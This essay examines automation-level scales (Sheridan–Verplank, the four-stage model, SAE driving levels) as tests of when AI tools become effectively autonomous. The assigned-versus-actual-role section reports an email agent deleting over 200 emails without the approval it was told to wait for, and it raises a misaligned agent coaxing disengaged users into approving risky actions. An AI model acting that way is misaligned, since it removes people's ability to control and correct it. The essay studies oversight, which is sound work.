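# Levels-of-automation frameworks as tests of where tool use becomes autonomy

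## What would a test for autonomy have to show?

A levels-of-automation framework is a scale that grades how a person and a machine divide a task between them. The person does everything at the lowest level, the machine does everything at the highest, and the levels in between mark steps in the handover. The best-known early scale, which has ten levels, comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how operators on the surface could control vehicles and mechanical arms far below them. Engineers have since written scales for cars and, more recently, for AI agents, which take actions such as buying, clicking or deleting. Designers mostly use these scales to decide how much of a job to automate. It is harder to use them to find the point at which a tool that a person steers has become autonomous.

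Google's shopping assistant shows why that point is hard to find. In its simplest form, it watches an item and alerts the shopper when the price falls within budget. In November 2025, Google added an offer to buy the item on the merchant's site, but only after the shopper had confirmed the purchase and shipping details (Srinivasan, *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, 2025). Google's help page describes a review screen with the old price, the new price and the shopper's target price, and a button to go ahead. At its 2026 developer conference, Google described agents that buy without this confirmation. The shopper names brands, products and a spending limit, and the agent buys when it finds a match (Google, *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop*, 2026). Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026)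 reports that by November 2026 the Gemini assistant was comparing phone chargers, asking about wattage and colour, finding a discount code and checking out, with an optional spending cap set beforehand by the user. Google says the agent makes mistakes and sometimes hands the final click back to the user (Rijo, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, 2026).

The shopper stays nominally in charge throughout, since the account, card and budget are the shopper's. One could argue that the assistant stopped being a tool the day it first bought something without asking, or that it is still a tool because a person sets the limits.

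### Automation, supervision and steering

Automation is the broadest of the terms needed here. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as a device or system accomplishing on its own a function that a human used to carry out. Dishwashers and price alerts both meet this definition. Automation also comes in degrees. Gawron recounts in *Automation in Aviation* (2019) that Wiener, in 1987, placed aircraft on two continuous dimensions, according to how much of the controlling and how much of the monitoring the computer does.

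In supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors while a computer carries out the task. In the late 1970s, engineers at MIT were building a robot arm that worked this way. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut, recorded the position and entered a short program: grip, turn half a circle, pull, measure the resistance, and repeat until the nut came free. The operator could then start the routine with one button and watch, or take back control by pulling on the control stick. The arm acted alone for a short while, and the computer even determined whether the nut was off, yet few people would call it autonomous in any sense that should worry them.

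The arm is a tool because a person who understands the job still determines what happens. A human-steered tool is a system whose consequential actions depend on a person's informed decisions. A system has effective autonomy when outcomes no longer depend on a person's informed judgement, whatever role that person formally holds.

Both definitions depend heavily on the word "informed". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) draws on psychology, law and philosophy to set out four conditions for a human overseer to reduce the risks of an AI system. The overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable "epistemic access" (knowledge of what matters in the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A shopper who has a working cancel button but doesn't know what is in the basket has the causal power but lacks the knowledge. The shopper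 can still stop the purchase, but it doesn't depend on their informed judgment.

These definitions are imprecise, because people will disagree about which actions are consequential and how much a person must know to count as informed. Even so, they imply that a test for autonomy would have to detect a change in what outcomes depend on.

A test for autonomy matters to people who hope to avoid the risks of misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its users do not share) by keeping AI a tool. If nobody can tell when a tool has become autonomous in effect, a developer could keep calling its system a tool after that point without anyone noticing.

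### Autonomy is separate from capability

A system can be very capable, meaning that it performs well, and still have little freedom to act, so capability alone does not make it autonomous. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a data engineering agent in use at a large company. They rated its capability as high but deliberately held it to a lower level of permitted autonomy, citing risk, the reversibility of its actions and the organisation's readiness. They compare this with how firms treat staff, where an employee may be fully able to do a task and still need a signature first.

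An agent can also have little capability and a lot of autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of sums unsupervised. They use the example to separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, but it also separates autonomy from capability. They treat autonomy as a design decision, the extent to which developers build an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

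The separation holds by definition, but less strictly in practice. Feng and colleagues note that some information may be too complex for the user to understand, in which case involving the user could make the result worse. That user may still have an approval button but no longer contributes any judgement, even though the developer hasn't changed the design. Rising capability can therefore lead to effective autonomy even when nobody has decided to grant it.

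### Four places to draw the line

The earliest place to draw a line is where the machine chooses the action instead of the person. A five-step scale from 1995 by Endsley and Kiris, which Gawron summarises, has two adjacent steps on either side of this line. In "decision support", the system suggests while the human decides and acts. In the next step up, "consensual AI", the system decides and acts and the human concurs. A price alert for boots that the shopper picked falls below the line, while an assistant that compares chargers and settles on one falls above it, even if it asks before paying. But suggesting already involves choosing, since whoever draws up a shortlist of three chargers has discarded all the others, and the shopper never sees them. Zheng and colleagues make the related point that agents that only give advice can still degrade the human's decisions.

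A second candidate is the moment the machine acts without approval. This is attractive because the change is usually easy to identify, as when a confirmation screen is removed. Approval means that the machine may act only after a person says yes. A veto is a weaker rule, under which the machine will act unless a person stops it in time. Vetoes are hard to classify by this test because they treat silence as consent, even when the person is silent because they are asleep.

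A person can also approve the terms of an act instead of the act itself, and then it becomes unclear what they approved. Someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not each choice the agent makes within it, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). The standard it reports on would halt the riskier choices until a person agrees to them. By contrast, when a shopper specifies the brand, the model and the highest acceptable price, an agent that buys the item is carrying out a decision the shopper made with full information. Neither purchase involves a confirmation screen, but the agent makes most of the decisions only when it books the holiday.

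The line could instead go where the person no longer has to watch. Zheng and colleagues' informal names for their upper levels fit this idea. With "eyes on", people supervise an agent as it works through a task. With "mind on", they set goals and limits in advance and do not oversee the steps. With "mind off", they set only policies. On this view, tool use becomes autonomy between "eyes on" and "mind on". Scheduled tasks on a consumer assistant would already count as autonomous, since they are meant to run without anyone present. Google warns in its help page *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* that a user who is offline when a scheduled action runs may be unable to stop it from doing something unintended, and advises against scheduling anything important or sensitive.

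The last candidate is the point at which the person can no longer take over competently. Unlike the others, this is a fact about the person. In Gawron's summary, Wiener associated the fully automatic end of his continuum with boredom, complacency and "erosion of competence". Two pilots with the same autopilot could be on opposite sides of this point, and one pilot could pass it over some years while the autopilot stayed unchanged, so a manufacturer cannot specify it for the autopilot alone.

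Competence comes closest to what effective autonomy is about, but the match is imperfect. Stopping or redirecting a task may take much less knowledge than doing it, and how much less will vary from task to task. For example, a homeowner who could never rewire a house can still make an informed decision to send the electrician away.

Systems do not have to cross these lines in a fixed order, so a single scale may not be able to represent them all. For example, a manager might sign off on each contract an agent drafts in a language the manager cannot read. The manager still has the power of approval but has already lost the ability to take over.

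### Assigned role and actual role

Three of these lines describe the person's assigned role, which is what the person is supposed to do under the system's design and instructions. This may differ from the actual role, which is what the person notices, decides and changes while the system runs.

A person's assigned role can differ from their actual role, as Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, found in February 2026. Yue had been trying out OpenClaw, an AI agent, on email, and had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). This went well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when Yue connected the main inbox, the agent deleted more than 200 emails without waiting for approval. Yue sent messages ordering it to stop, but they didn't work. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote (Krebs on Security,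 2026), and had to run to the computer the agent was working on. Yue was supposed to approve each deletion but could only watch until reaching the computer. A grader using the written instruction would still have classified the arrangement as one that required human approval.

In that case the machine departed from the arrangement, and the failure was obvious. The person can also depart from it, which is much harder to notice. Suppose two shoppers use the version of Google's checkout that asks for confirmation. One reads the review screen, notices that the size is wrong and cancels. The other has tapped the button thirty times without a problem and no longer reads the screen. Both have the same assigned role, but the second does almost nothing beyond tapping the button. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" as an open problem for agents whose users mainly approve actions. They add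 a more troubling possibility, that a misaligned agent could exploit a user's disengagement by gradually persuading them to approve risky actions.

Careful users are affected too. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wrote in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. Someone who used to compare prices and now confirms purchases has a different job, with different things to pay attention to and fewer reasons to pay attention. A scale that records only the assigned role cannot capture this change, so it could classify a system correctly by its own rules and still miss effective autonomy entirely.

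### Three questions for every framework

Autonomy scales may measure different things, so the first question to ask of any scale is what it grades. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the criteria in use, finds that some are based on the agent's task performance, some on the agent's role towards the user, and some on the user's role towards the agent. The data engineering agent would correctly score high on a scale of performance and lower on a scale of permission.

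The next question is where the line would fall. A framework might have a boundary between two grades at one of the four places above, or that place might fall within a grade, so that systems on both sides of the line get the same number. The framework might also have no place for the line at all. This is likely for a line based on competence, which can change while the machine stays the same.

Feng and colleagues propose a procedure that outside evaluators could use to check an agent's level of autonomy. The evaluator first runs the agent with no human help, and if it reaches a set standard on all the tasks, it gets the top level. If it falls short, the evaluator adds help round by round, beginning with simple approvals and rejections and moving on to advice, and sets the level by how much help the agent needed. The level therefore rests on observed behaviour rather than the developer's description.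 But the procedure measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, so an agent that presses on without asking and gets much of the work wrong would fail the unaided round and earn a lower level, even though nobody was steering it. The test also supplies a helper who stands by and keeps a log, and an ordinary user, such as a shopper with a phone, can't be assumed to do this.

Records from real use also have gaps. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes an invented case in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. The retailer has a record of a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records can be accurate without showing whether the user authorised the purchase. The article proposes linking the user,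 the agent and the task in one verifiable chain, with a check before each action. That could show what the user had permitted, but not whether the user had understood it.

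## Where does the Sheridan–Verplank scale put the line?

### The problem underwater

In the 1970s, divers did much of the work on the seabed, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. A crewed submersible could do some of the same work, but its pressure hull and life support made it far more expensive than an uncrewed version. The other choice was a teleoperator, a machine with cameras and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Teleoperators were clumsy because operators had to see through a camera in murky water and work with an arm much less dexterous than a hand, and the signals could be late or noisy.

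Full automation wasn't available either. Many undersea jobs are different each time, so a fixed routine can't do them, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could work out for itself what to do. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes how Sheridan and Verplank responded by proposing supervisory control and automation by degrees. Automating by degrees would bring some of the benefits of an autonomous machine before anyone could build one. Sheridan and Verplank thought that as computers improved, some human functions might disappear while the demands on others grew, so they didn't expect the operator's job to shrink.

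### Ten levels for a single decision

The original scale is a three-page table in a 188-page report. According to the table's title, it covers decision making "for a single elemental decisive step". A level therefore describes how a person and a computer handle one decision, such as which valve to close, rather than a whole dive.

Most people know the scale from a shorter list. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992, and Parasuraman and colleagues printed nearly the same list in 2000. The construction-industry wiki Designing Buildings stays closer to the 1978 wording. The comparison below paraphrases both versions.

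| Level | Original version (1978) | Short version (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the job over, and the computer carries it out | The computer gives no help |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer lays out all the options |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and makes a recommendation, which the person may ignore | The computer cuts the options to a few |
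| 4 | The computer picks an action, and the person decides whether to do it | The computer proposes one option |
| 5 | The computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its proposal if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer picks an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
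| 7 | The computer does the job and always reports what it did | The computer acts and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | The computer does the job and reports only if the person asks | The computer acts and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the job and reports only if it judges that the person should know | The computer acts and reports only if it chooses to |
| 10 | The computer judges whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

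The original table also had one column for what the human does and another for what the computer does, with arrows between them. Johnson and colleagues list the functions that filled these columns: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party about it. This breakdown shows which functions move between the human and the computer from one level to the next. At level 5, for example, the computer takes over starting the action. It closes a valve once the person has agreed, whereas at level 4 it only picks the valve and the person decides whether to close it.

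Johnson and colleagues redraw level 6 as an example, adding the reporting functions from level 8 so that all the functions appear together. The person can request options, request a selection, approve the action and request a report. The computer gets the options, selects, starts and tells. They notice that the person has time to stop the action according to the description, but neither column contains a function for stopping it.

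### What the short version lost

The short list drops the column about the person and describes only the computer's side. This makes it easy to print and remember, but effective autonomy depends on what the person contributes. Johnson and colleagues also complain that both versions mix two kinds of activity. Getting options, selecting and starting are parts of the task itself, while requesting, approving and telling are parts of working together. A computer could take over much of the task and still leave the requesting, approving and telling intact.

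The bottom of the scale changed too. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), a study of how people and software can share the work of extracting information, describes the lowest 1978 levels as those where a human does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. This makes sense for a robot arm on the seabed, which had to do the physical work however little the computer decided. In the short version, level 1 means the computer gives no help. The original scale was therefore mostly about who decides, while the short one can look like it is about who does the work.

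A change at level 6 matters more for the question of steering. In the 1978 version, the computer informed the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but in the 1992 version the person had only "a restricted time to veto". If one shopping agent announced each purchase a day ahead and another announced it five seconds ahead, both would be at level 6 under the 1992 wording. Only the first would meet the 1978 description, which required enough time to use the veto.

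The top two levels of the original scale differ in who starts the job. At level 9 the computer does a job that someone has given it, and at level 10 it also judges whether the job should be done. The short version replaces this with a computer that ignores the human, which sounds more alarming but is less exact. Later accounts sometimes combine the two versions. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* follows the short version at the lowest level, where the computer offers no assistance, but is closer to the original at the highest, where the computer does the task and decides whether to tell anyone.

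The title of the 1978 table, which limited the levels to a single step, also dropped out of use. Johnson and colleagues say researchers then applied the levels to whole systems with many people and machines. They argue that a machine has a level of autonomy only in relation to a task. The cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military competition for driverless vehicles, were meant to be fully autonomous on the competition course, but they might have been far from autonomous if sent out for groceries. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. A thermostat is near level 10 for the single decision to turn on the heating, because it does so without asking or telling anyone.

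### Levels 2 to 4: who picks the options?

In the short version of the scale, the computer shows the person every option at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. It never acts without the person at these levels, which is a reason to count all three as tool use. But if the line belongs where the machine does the choosing, level 4 is the obvious place for it, because the person can only accept or reject the option the computer has picked.

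But the computer may in effect make the choice earlier, when it narrows the options. If a salvage operator's computer shows three ways to grip a piece of wreckage and two are obviously bad, it has in effect picked the grip, though the system is still at level 3. Johnson and colleagues ask whether getting the options is really a lower level of autonomy than selecting one. A computer that filters the options may have more power than the person choosing among them if that person has no other way to find out what the options are. Even at level 2, where the computer is supposed to list every option, the operator may have no way to check that the list is complete.

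Many working tools are at these low levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) looked at software in which people and computers jointly explore data through charts. It found only five of the ten levels in use, and most of its examples narrow the user's possible actions to a curated set. One tool, Dupo, which helps designers adapt charts to different screens, mainly offers several suggestions but also has a simplified module that recommends a single next step. Its level therefore depends on which part the designer is using.

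The time a person has to decide can matter more than the number of options. Inagaki puts an aircraft's collision avoidance system at level 4. When the system predicts a mid-air collision, it gives the pilots an instruction such as "climb, climb, climb", but only the pilots can carry it out. They are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, and they may disregard the instruction only when they are sure it is wrong. This is probably the right design for an emergency, but a pilot who obeys within five seconds contributes much less judgement than a shopper who has a day to cancel a purchase, even though the shopper's agent is at a higher level.

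### Approval and veto: levels 5 and 6

Inagaki explicitly places one important line between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 or lower, the human remains the final authority. At level 6 or higher, the system violates human-centred automation, the principle that a human operator must keep the final say. A machine that can act while the person says nothing is past level 5. No other boundary on the scale has such a clear rule, and an inspector could apply it without knowing anything about the operator.

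The default changes at this boundary. If the operator is awake, well informed and has enough time, the two levels may produce the same outcomes, because the operator would refuse at one level whatever they would veto at the other.

Inattentive operators are the harder case. With them, an approval rule is safer than a veto rule only if they leave unread requests unanswered. Suppose a machine makes 100 bad proposals, and the operator examines 20 of them and catches 15. Under a veto rule, the 80 unexamined proposals go ahead along with the 5 the operator missed, so 85 bad actions happen. Under an approval rule, only 5 happen if the operator leaves the 80 unanswered, but 85 happen if the operator taps "yes" to clear the queue.

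There are also good reasons to go past level 5. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse's observation that people need an aid most when they have the least attention to spare for it. A person with enough time to instruct and supervise the aid could probably do the task with little help. Inagaki's example is a ground collision system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up and, if the pilot does nothing, takes control and pulls up itself. This is level 6, and a level 5 version would be useless to a pilot who had lost consciousness.

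Inagaki, Furukawa and Niwa compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in a computer simulation of a nuclear power plant, under various assumptions about how reliable the human and the automation were. A tube had ruptured in a steam generator, and the emergency procedure included shutting off the coolant flow at a particular pipe. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the sequence of tasks, and level 7 was best for the operator's mental workload, so level 5, which requires the operator's approval, was best on neither measure. These results give designers a reason to cross the line by dropping the approval requirement, but they do not show how that affects the operator's ability to steer the system, because the simulation did not measure whether operators understood what they were approving.

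Some systems cross the line while in use. Inagaki describes several modes of Aegis, a naval combat system. In one, the computer prepares the weapon, but an operator has to press the fire button. In the fully automatic mode, the ship defends itself without the operator, because an attack may leave too little time for a person to respond. Someone who understands the danger and selects the automatic mode for the next ten minutes has made an informed and consequential decision, but the scale rates only the launches that follow.

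### Levels 7 to 9: what does the person hear afterwards?

From level 7 upwards, the computer acts without giving the person a chance to stop it. Levels 7, 8 and 9 divide decisions and actions in the same way, and differ only in how the person finds out what the computer did. At level 7 the computer always reports, at level 8 the person has to ask, and at level 9 the computer judges whether the person should know. An email agent that clears out old messages would send a list of deletions every evening at level 7, keep a log that the user can open at level 8, and mention a deletion at level 9 when it judges the deletion important.

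So the scale grades information as well as control. Information matters even though it comes too late to change the action. A user who sees from the evening list that the agent has deleted an invoice can restore it and change the instructions. *Human control of AI systems* breaks the supervisor's job into five steps: planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from experience. A person at level 7 can still plan, teach and learn. This may be enough to steer the agent if its actions are reversible and the same kind of decision recurs, but it would not be enough for an agent that wires money abroad once.

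But a person can be told what the computer did without understanding it. The levels specify whether the computer reports its actions, but not whether it gives a reason or whether the person could follow one. A user who gets 200 lines every evening may stop reading them within a week, while a user at level 8 may open the log on a hunch and find the one deletion that matters. The second user understands more of what the agent is doing, despite the higher level of automation. However, level 8 also requires the person to know enough to ask, and people who have lost track of the system are the least likely to do so.

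The point on the scale at which a person no longer has to watch falls roughly between levels 6 and 7. As Johnson and colleagues point out, a person who can stop an action in time must be following it while it happens. Above that point, it is enough to report the action to the person afterward. The scale doesn't mark the point at which the person can no longer take over competently. Each of its ten levels describes an arrangement, and finding out whether people can recover control under that arrangement takes experiments such as the one Endsley and Kaber later ran.

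### Level 10: is this autonomy?

Even level 10, the strongest candidate on the scale, is not enough to show effective autonomy. At that level the computer ignores the person, who has no influence on the decision, but someone may still control the larger task that the step belongs to. A thermostat, for example, is near level 10, but a homeowner who sets it to 19 degrees controls the heating, because the decision that matters is the temperature and the homeowner made it in advance.

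Johnson and colleagues separate two meanings of autonomy that help to explain this. Self-sufficiency is the ability to work without outside help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. Their example of self-sufficiency is a robot vacuum cleaner that can clean a room without assistance. Their example of limited self-directedness is the Mars rover, which NASA engineers tightly controlled. The machine in their redrawn level 6 is fully self-sufficient, since it can do every part of the task, but it has no self-directedness, since it works only at the person's request.

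A high level on the short scale can result from either. The 1978 wording of level 10 is better here because it has the computer judge whether to do the job, which is a form of self-direction. Johnson and colleagues infer that the rest of the original scale assumes a human who starts the activity and has some duty to monitor it, since only the human can request options and only the computer has to report back. If so, the original scale reaches self-direction only at its last level, after most of the ways a person could lose influence.

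### Four stages, each with its own level

By 2000 it was clear that one number covered too many different things. Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level.

Inagaki gives examples of each. Radar acquires information, and a more automated system also filters it. On some aircraft, for example, if an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell stays silent until the plane reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, to avoid distracting the pilots at the worst moment. A control room screen automates analysis by predicting how the pressure in a reactor will change. An expert system that offers several diagnoses is at level 2 or 3 for decision-making, and one that offers only the most likely diagnosis is at level 4. An ordinary photocopier can have several levels of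 automation for carrying out an action, depending on whether the user sorts and staples by hand or leaves it to the machine.

The fire bell would be hard to place on the original scale because the system takes no action that affects the flight and leaves every decision about the aircraft to the pilots, yet briefly determines what they know. Inagaki makes a similar point about displays that handle noncritical tasks automatically so that the operator can concentrate on the important ones. These displays are at level 7 or higher because the computer decides which tasks are important, usually without the operator's involvement.

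A hypothetical hospital system that monitors patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how the four numbers work together. The numbers are rough because the scale's ten descriptions are about options and actions, so they fit the first two stages only loosely.

| Stage | What the hospital system does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collects vital signs, test results and notes, and reports the ones it ranks as important | 7 |
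| Analysing it | Turns them into a single risk score, and explains the score only in cases it flags as unusual | 9 |
| Choosing an action | Recommends one treatment | 4 |
| Carrying it out | Nothing; a doctor orders the drug and a nurse gives it | 1 |

The profile is 7-9-4-1. A simple infusion pump, by comparison, has a profile of 1-1-1-7. The doctor examines the patient, diagnoses the problem, and chooses the drug and dose. The pump then delivers the drug and displays the amount.

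Neither profile is higher than the other at every stage, so the model does not rank them. Ranking them requires an extra rule, and different rules give different answers. The pump is much more autonomous if only the action stage counts, at 7 against 1. The hospital system is ahead if the profiles are compared by their highest number, 9 against 7, or by their average, 5.25 against 2.5. But an average of 5.25 is strange for the hospital system, because it is just above the level at which a computer acts on approval, and the hospital system never acts.

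On a single ten-level scale, the line only had to fall between two levels. Four stages with ten levels each allow 10,000 profiles, and a line would have to divide all of them into tools and autonomous systems. One such rule would be to call a system autonomous whenever its action level is above 5. That would make the infusion pump autonomous and the hospital system a tool, which seems backwards if the doctors have come to rely on the risk score.

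The stages also affect one another. *Algorithms in the court*, a study of how fair people think automated court decisions would be, defines levels of automation separately for each stage of a judge's work. At the "full" level of information acquisition, the computer gathers, filters and prioritises the data without displaying any of it. A court could combine this with a fully manual decision, but the judge would then be deciding the case without having seen the evidence.

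Medicine has adopted similar divisions but tended to combine them into one scale. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that international guidance on medical electrical equipment describes a device's autonomy by whether it generates, selects, executes and monitors options. For surgical robots, the same article uses a simplified scale of six grades, from no autonomy to full autonomy. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four dimensions so that a single label can't hide important differences. One dimension covers which people set the goals, approve risky actions, can override the system and remain accountable. But the paper also sorts systems into low, assistant, task-based and high autonomy. Hospitals and regulators probably need short labels like these, but they omit the detail that the four dimensions were meant to keep.

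### Is a person who approves the machine's only option steering?

Suppose the hospital system reports a high risk of sepsis and recommends one antibiotic, and the doctor orders it. The system selected the evidence, analyzed it and chose the drug, and the doctor only agreed. On the profile, the system looks like a tool because it recommends but does not act.

Whether the doctor is steering depends on what would have happened if the recommendation had been wrong. One doctor might examine the patient, find an allergy in notes that the system had ranked as unimportant, and order a different drug. The outcome then depends on the doctor's judgement, even when the doctor agrees with the system. Another doctor, with forty patients and only the score to go on, would have ordered whatever the system recommended. Both cases have the same profile, 7-9-4-1.

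Requiring the doctor to redo the analysis would be too strict. Doctors rely on blood counts without counting the cells, and we don't say that the laboratory machine is treating the patient. But a blood count is one piece of evidence among several, and the doctor still has to work out what it means and what to do about it. When a system gives a single recommendation based on a single score, the doctor only has to decide whether to accept it, and most of the evidence for that decision comes from the same system.

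Better displays could help. Johnson and colleagues rework their level 6 example by listing what each party needs from the other. To approve an action well, the person needs the reasoning behind it and some measure of the computer's confidence. To choose, the person also needs a list of options, a ranking and the factors that affect the choice. They warn that if the computer goes straight from getting options to selecting one, the person loses access to the options and becomes less able to direct the system. This information would be useful to a doctor, but the machine produces it too, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could make the doctor less likely to refuse.

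An approver can therefore be steering, but only if they have an independent way to discover that the option is bad and enough time to use it. The doctor also needs to know of an alternative, since refusing a treatment without one may be worse than accepting it. The four numbers contain none of this information.

### What the scales were for

Nobody designed the scales as tests of autonomy, so faulting them for this is a little unfair. Sheridan and Verplank used the levels to describe the design options they saw for undersea vehicles. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". Parasuraman and colleagues offered their four-stage model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

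A US National Research Council committee used the scale this way for air traffic control, as Inagaki recounts. The committee decided that acquiring and analysing information could be highly automated, as much of it already was through radar and weather systems. Human controllers would still make the decisions, apart from certain aids then in development, and pilots would carry them out, largely by using autopilots. For decisions, the committee recommended a high level of automation for low-risk functions and a low level for high-risk ones. This is a sensible way to divide up a job, but it includes no claim that controllers will continue to understand the traffic well enough to decide.

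The scales have since gained other uses. According to *Human control of AI systems*, the 1978 levels still influence organisations' judgements of how advanced an artificial agent is. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the one-dimensional version "mind-limiting" because it treats more automation as less human control, although a system could have a lot of both. Some critics would abandon levels altogether.

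Even designers need more than the levels themselves to choose among them. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a choice of level by its effects on human performance. Johnson and colleagues object that this leaves the designer to build a system, try it, and then build another to compare it with. This takes a lot of work, but the trials would also show whether people read what they approve and notice when it is wrong, which a designer cannot learn from the level alone.

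## Where do the SAE driving levels put the line?

The best-known levels of automation today are those for cars. SAE International, a professional body for engineers, first issued its six levels of driving automation in January 2014, in the standard J3016. The current edition, written jointly with the international standards body ISO, is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A revision of the joint text began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project record at DIN, the German standards institute.

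In 2013, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published a study of how automation would affect the law. SAE adopted most of the study's levels and added one for full automation. This legal origin may be why the driving levels describe the person's role in much more detail than the undersea ones do.

### What counts as driving

The standard depends on its definition of the dynamic driving task, which is everything someone has to do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not deciding whether, when or where to travel. The standard borrows a distinction from 1985 between strategic effort (planning a trip), tactical effort (deciding to overtake) and operational effort (making small steering corrections), and counts only the last two as part of the dynamic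 driving task.

SAE calls watching the road and responding to it "object and event detection and response". A car that can't recognise a mattress lying in the road falls short at this task, even if it holds its lane and its following distance perfectly.

Fallback is the required response when the system fails or reaches its limits. Either someone takes over, or the car reaches a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes a crash less likely, such as on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. The standard treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a system can drive well and still have no safe way to stop when a sensor breaks.

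The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work. For one feature, this might be slow motorway traffic in fair weather, with clear lane markings.

### Five questions

A manufacturer can find a feature's level by asking five questions in order and stopping at the first "no". If all five answers are "yes", the feature is at Level 5, full driving automation.

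| Question about the feature | Level if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does it continuously control either steering or speed? | 0, no driving automation |
| Does it control both at once? | 1, driver assistance |
| Does it also do all the detecting and responding? | 2, partial driving automation |
| Does it also perform the fallback whenever necessary? | 3, conditional driving automation |
| Does it work without a limited operational design domain? | 4, high driving automation |

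The levels apply to the feature in use, not to the car. A commuter might drive to the motorway unaided (Level 0), turn on adaptive cruise control to keep a distance from the car ahead (Level 1), and then add automatic steering (Level 2). In a traffic jam, another feature might take over all the driving (Level 3), and at the office the commuter might get out and let the car park itself (Level 4).

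The word "continuously" in the first question puts both automatic emergency braking and ordinary cruise control at Level 0. Emergency braking steps in only for a moment, and ordinary cruise control doesn't respond to other traffic. Specialists don't always agree on a product's level. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a review of criticisms of the standard, puts lane keeping assistance at Level 1, while the standard excludes it by name as a momentary intervention. The term seems to refer to different products in the two documents, since the feature described in the review keeps the car centred in its lane.

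The last question is about where the feature works, while the first four are about what it does. SAE International acknowledges that these are independent dimensions and that it merged them for simplicity. As a result, some airport shuttles have been at Level 4 for decades because they run on a closed track where little can go wrong. A Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build.

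For this reason among others, the standard describes its levels as nominal, not ordinal. The numbers label different divisions of work, and a higher number doesn't mean a better or more sophisticated system. Kim and colleagues find that people still treat the levels as a ranking, which is unsurprising given that their names run from "no" to "full" automation.

### Levels 2 and 3: who is driving?

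At Level 2, the feature steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road and deal with whatever the feature misses. At Level 3, the system does all the driving while it is on, even with a person in the driver's seat.

Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, said in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that the committee wanted "a very bright line" here. Her example was Super Cruise, a General Motors feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. She said they are still driving because something may fall off the truck ahead and they must be ready to take over without notice.

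In driving, this boundary marks the point where the person no longer has to watch, and it is easier to find than on the Sheridan–Verplank scale. But a Level 3 user must still be "receptive", which the standard distinguishes from monitoring. Someone can notice a fire alarm, for example, without watching it. If a tyre bursts, a Level 3 user should feel the car pull to one side and take over, even if the system hasn't asked, but they don't have to notice if the glass falls out of a wing mirror.

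As long as nothing goes wrong, a Level 3 user contributes no judgement to the driving. Whether the car is still a tool depends on which decisions count as consequential. If every lane change counts, the car has effective autonomy once the user switches the feature on. But the car is still a tool for a user who understands the feature's limits if the decision that counts is whether to use it on this road in this weather.

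### Levels 3 and 4: who deals with failure?

A Level 3 system that reaches its limits asks the person to take over, and normally keeps driving for at least several seconds while they do. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop by itself, so the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and can go to sleep. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over by themselves when there is a clear hard shoulder, but they stay at Level 3 because they can't guarantee a safe stop. Wendling gives the example of a failure on a bridge with no shoulder.

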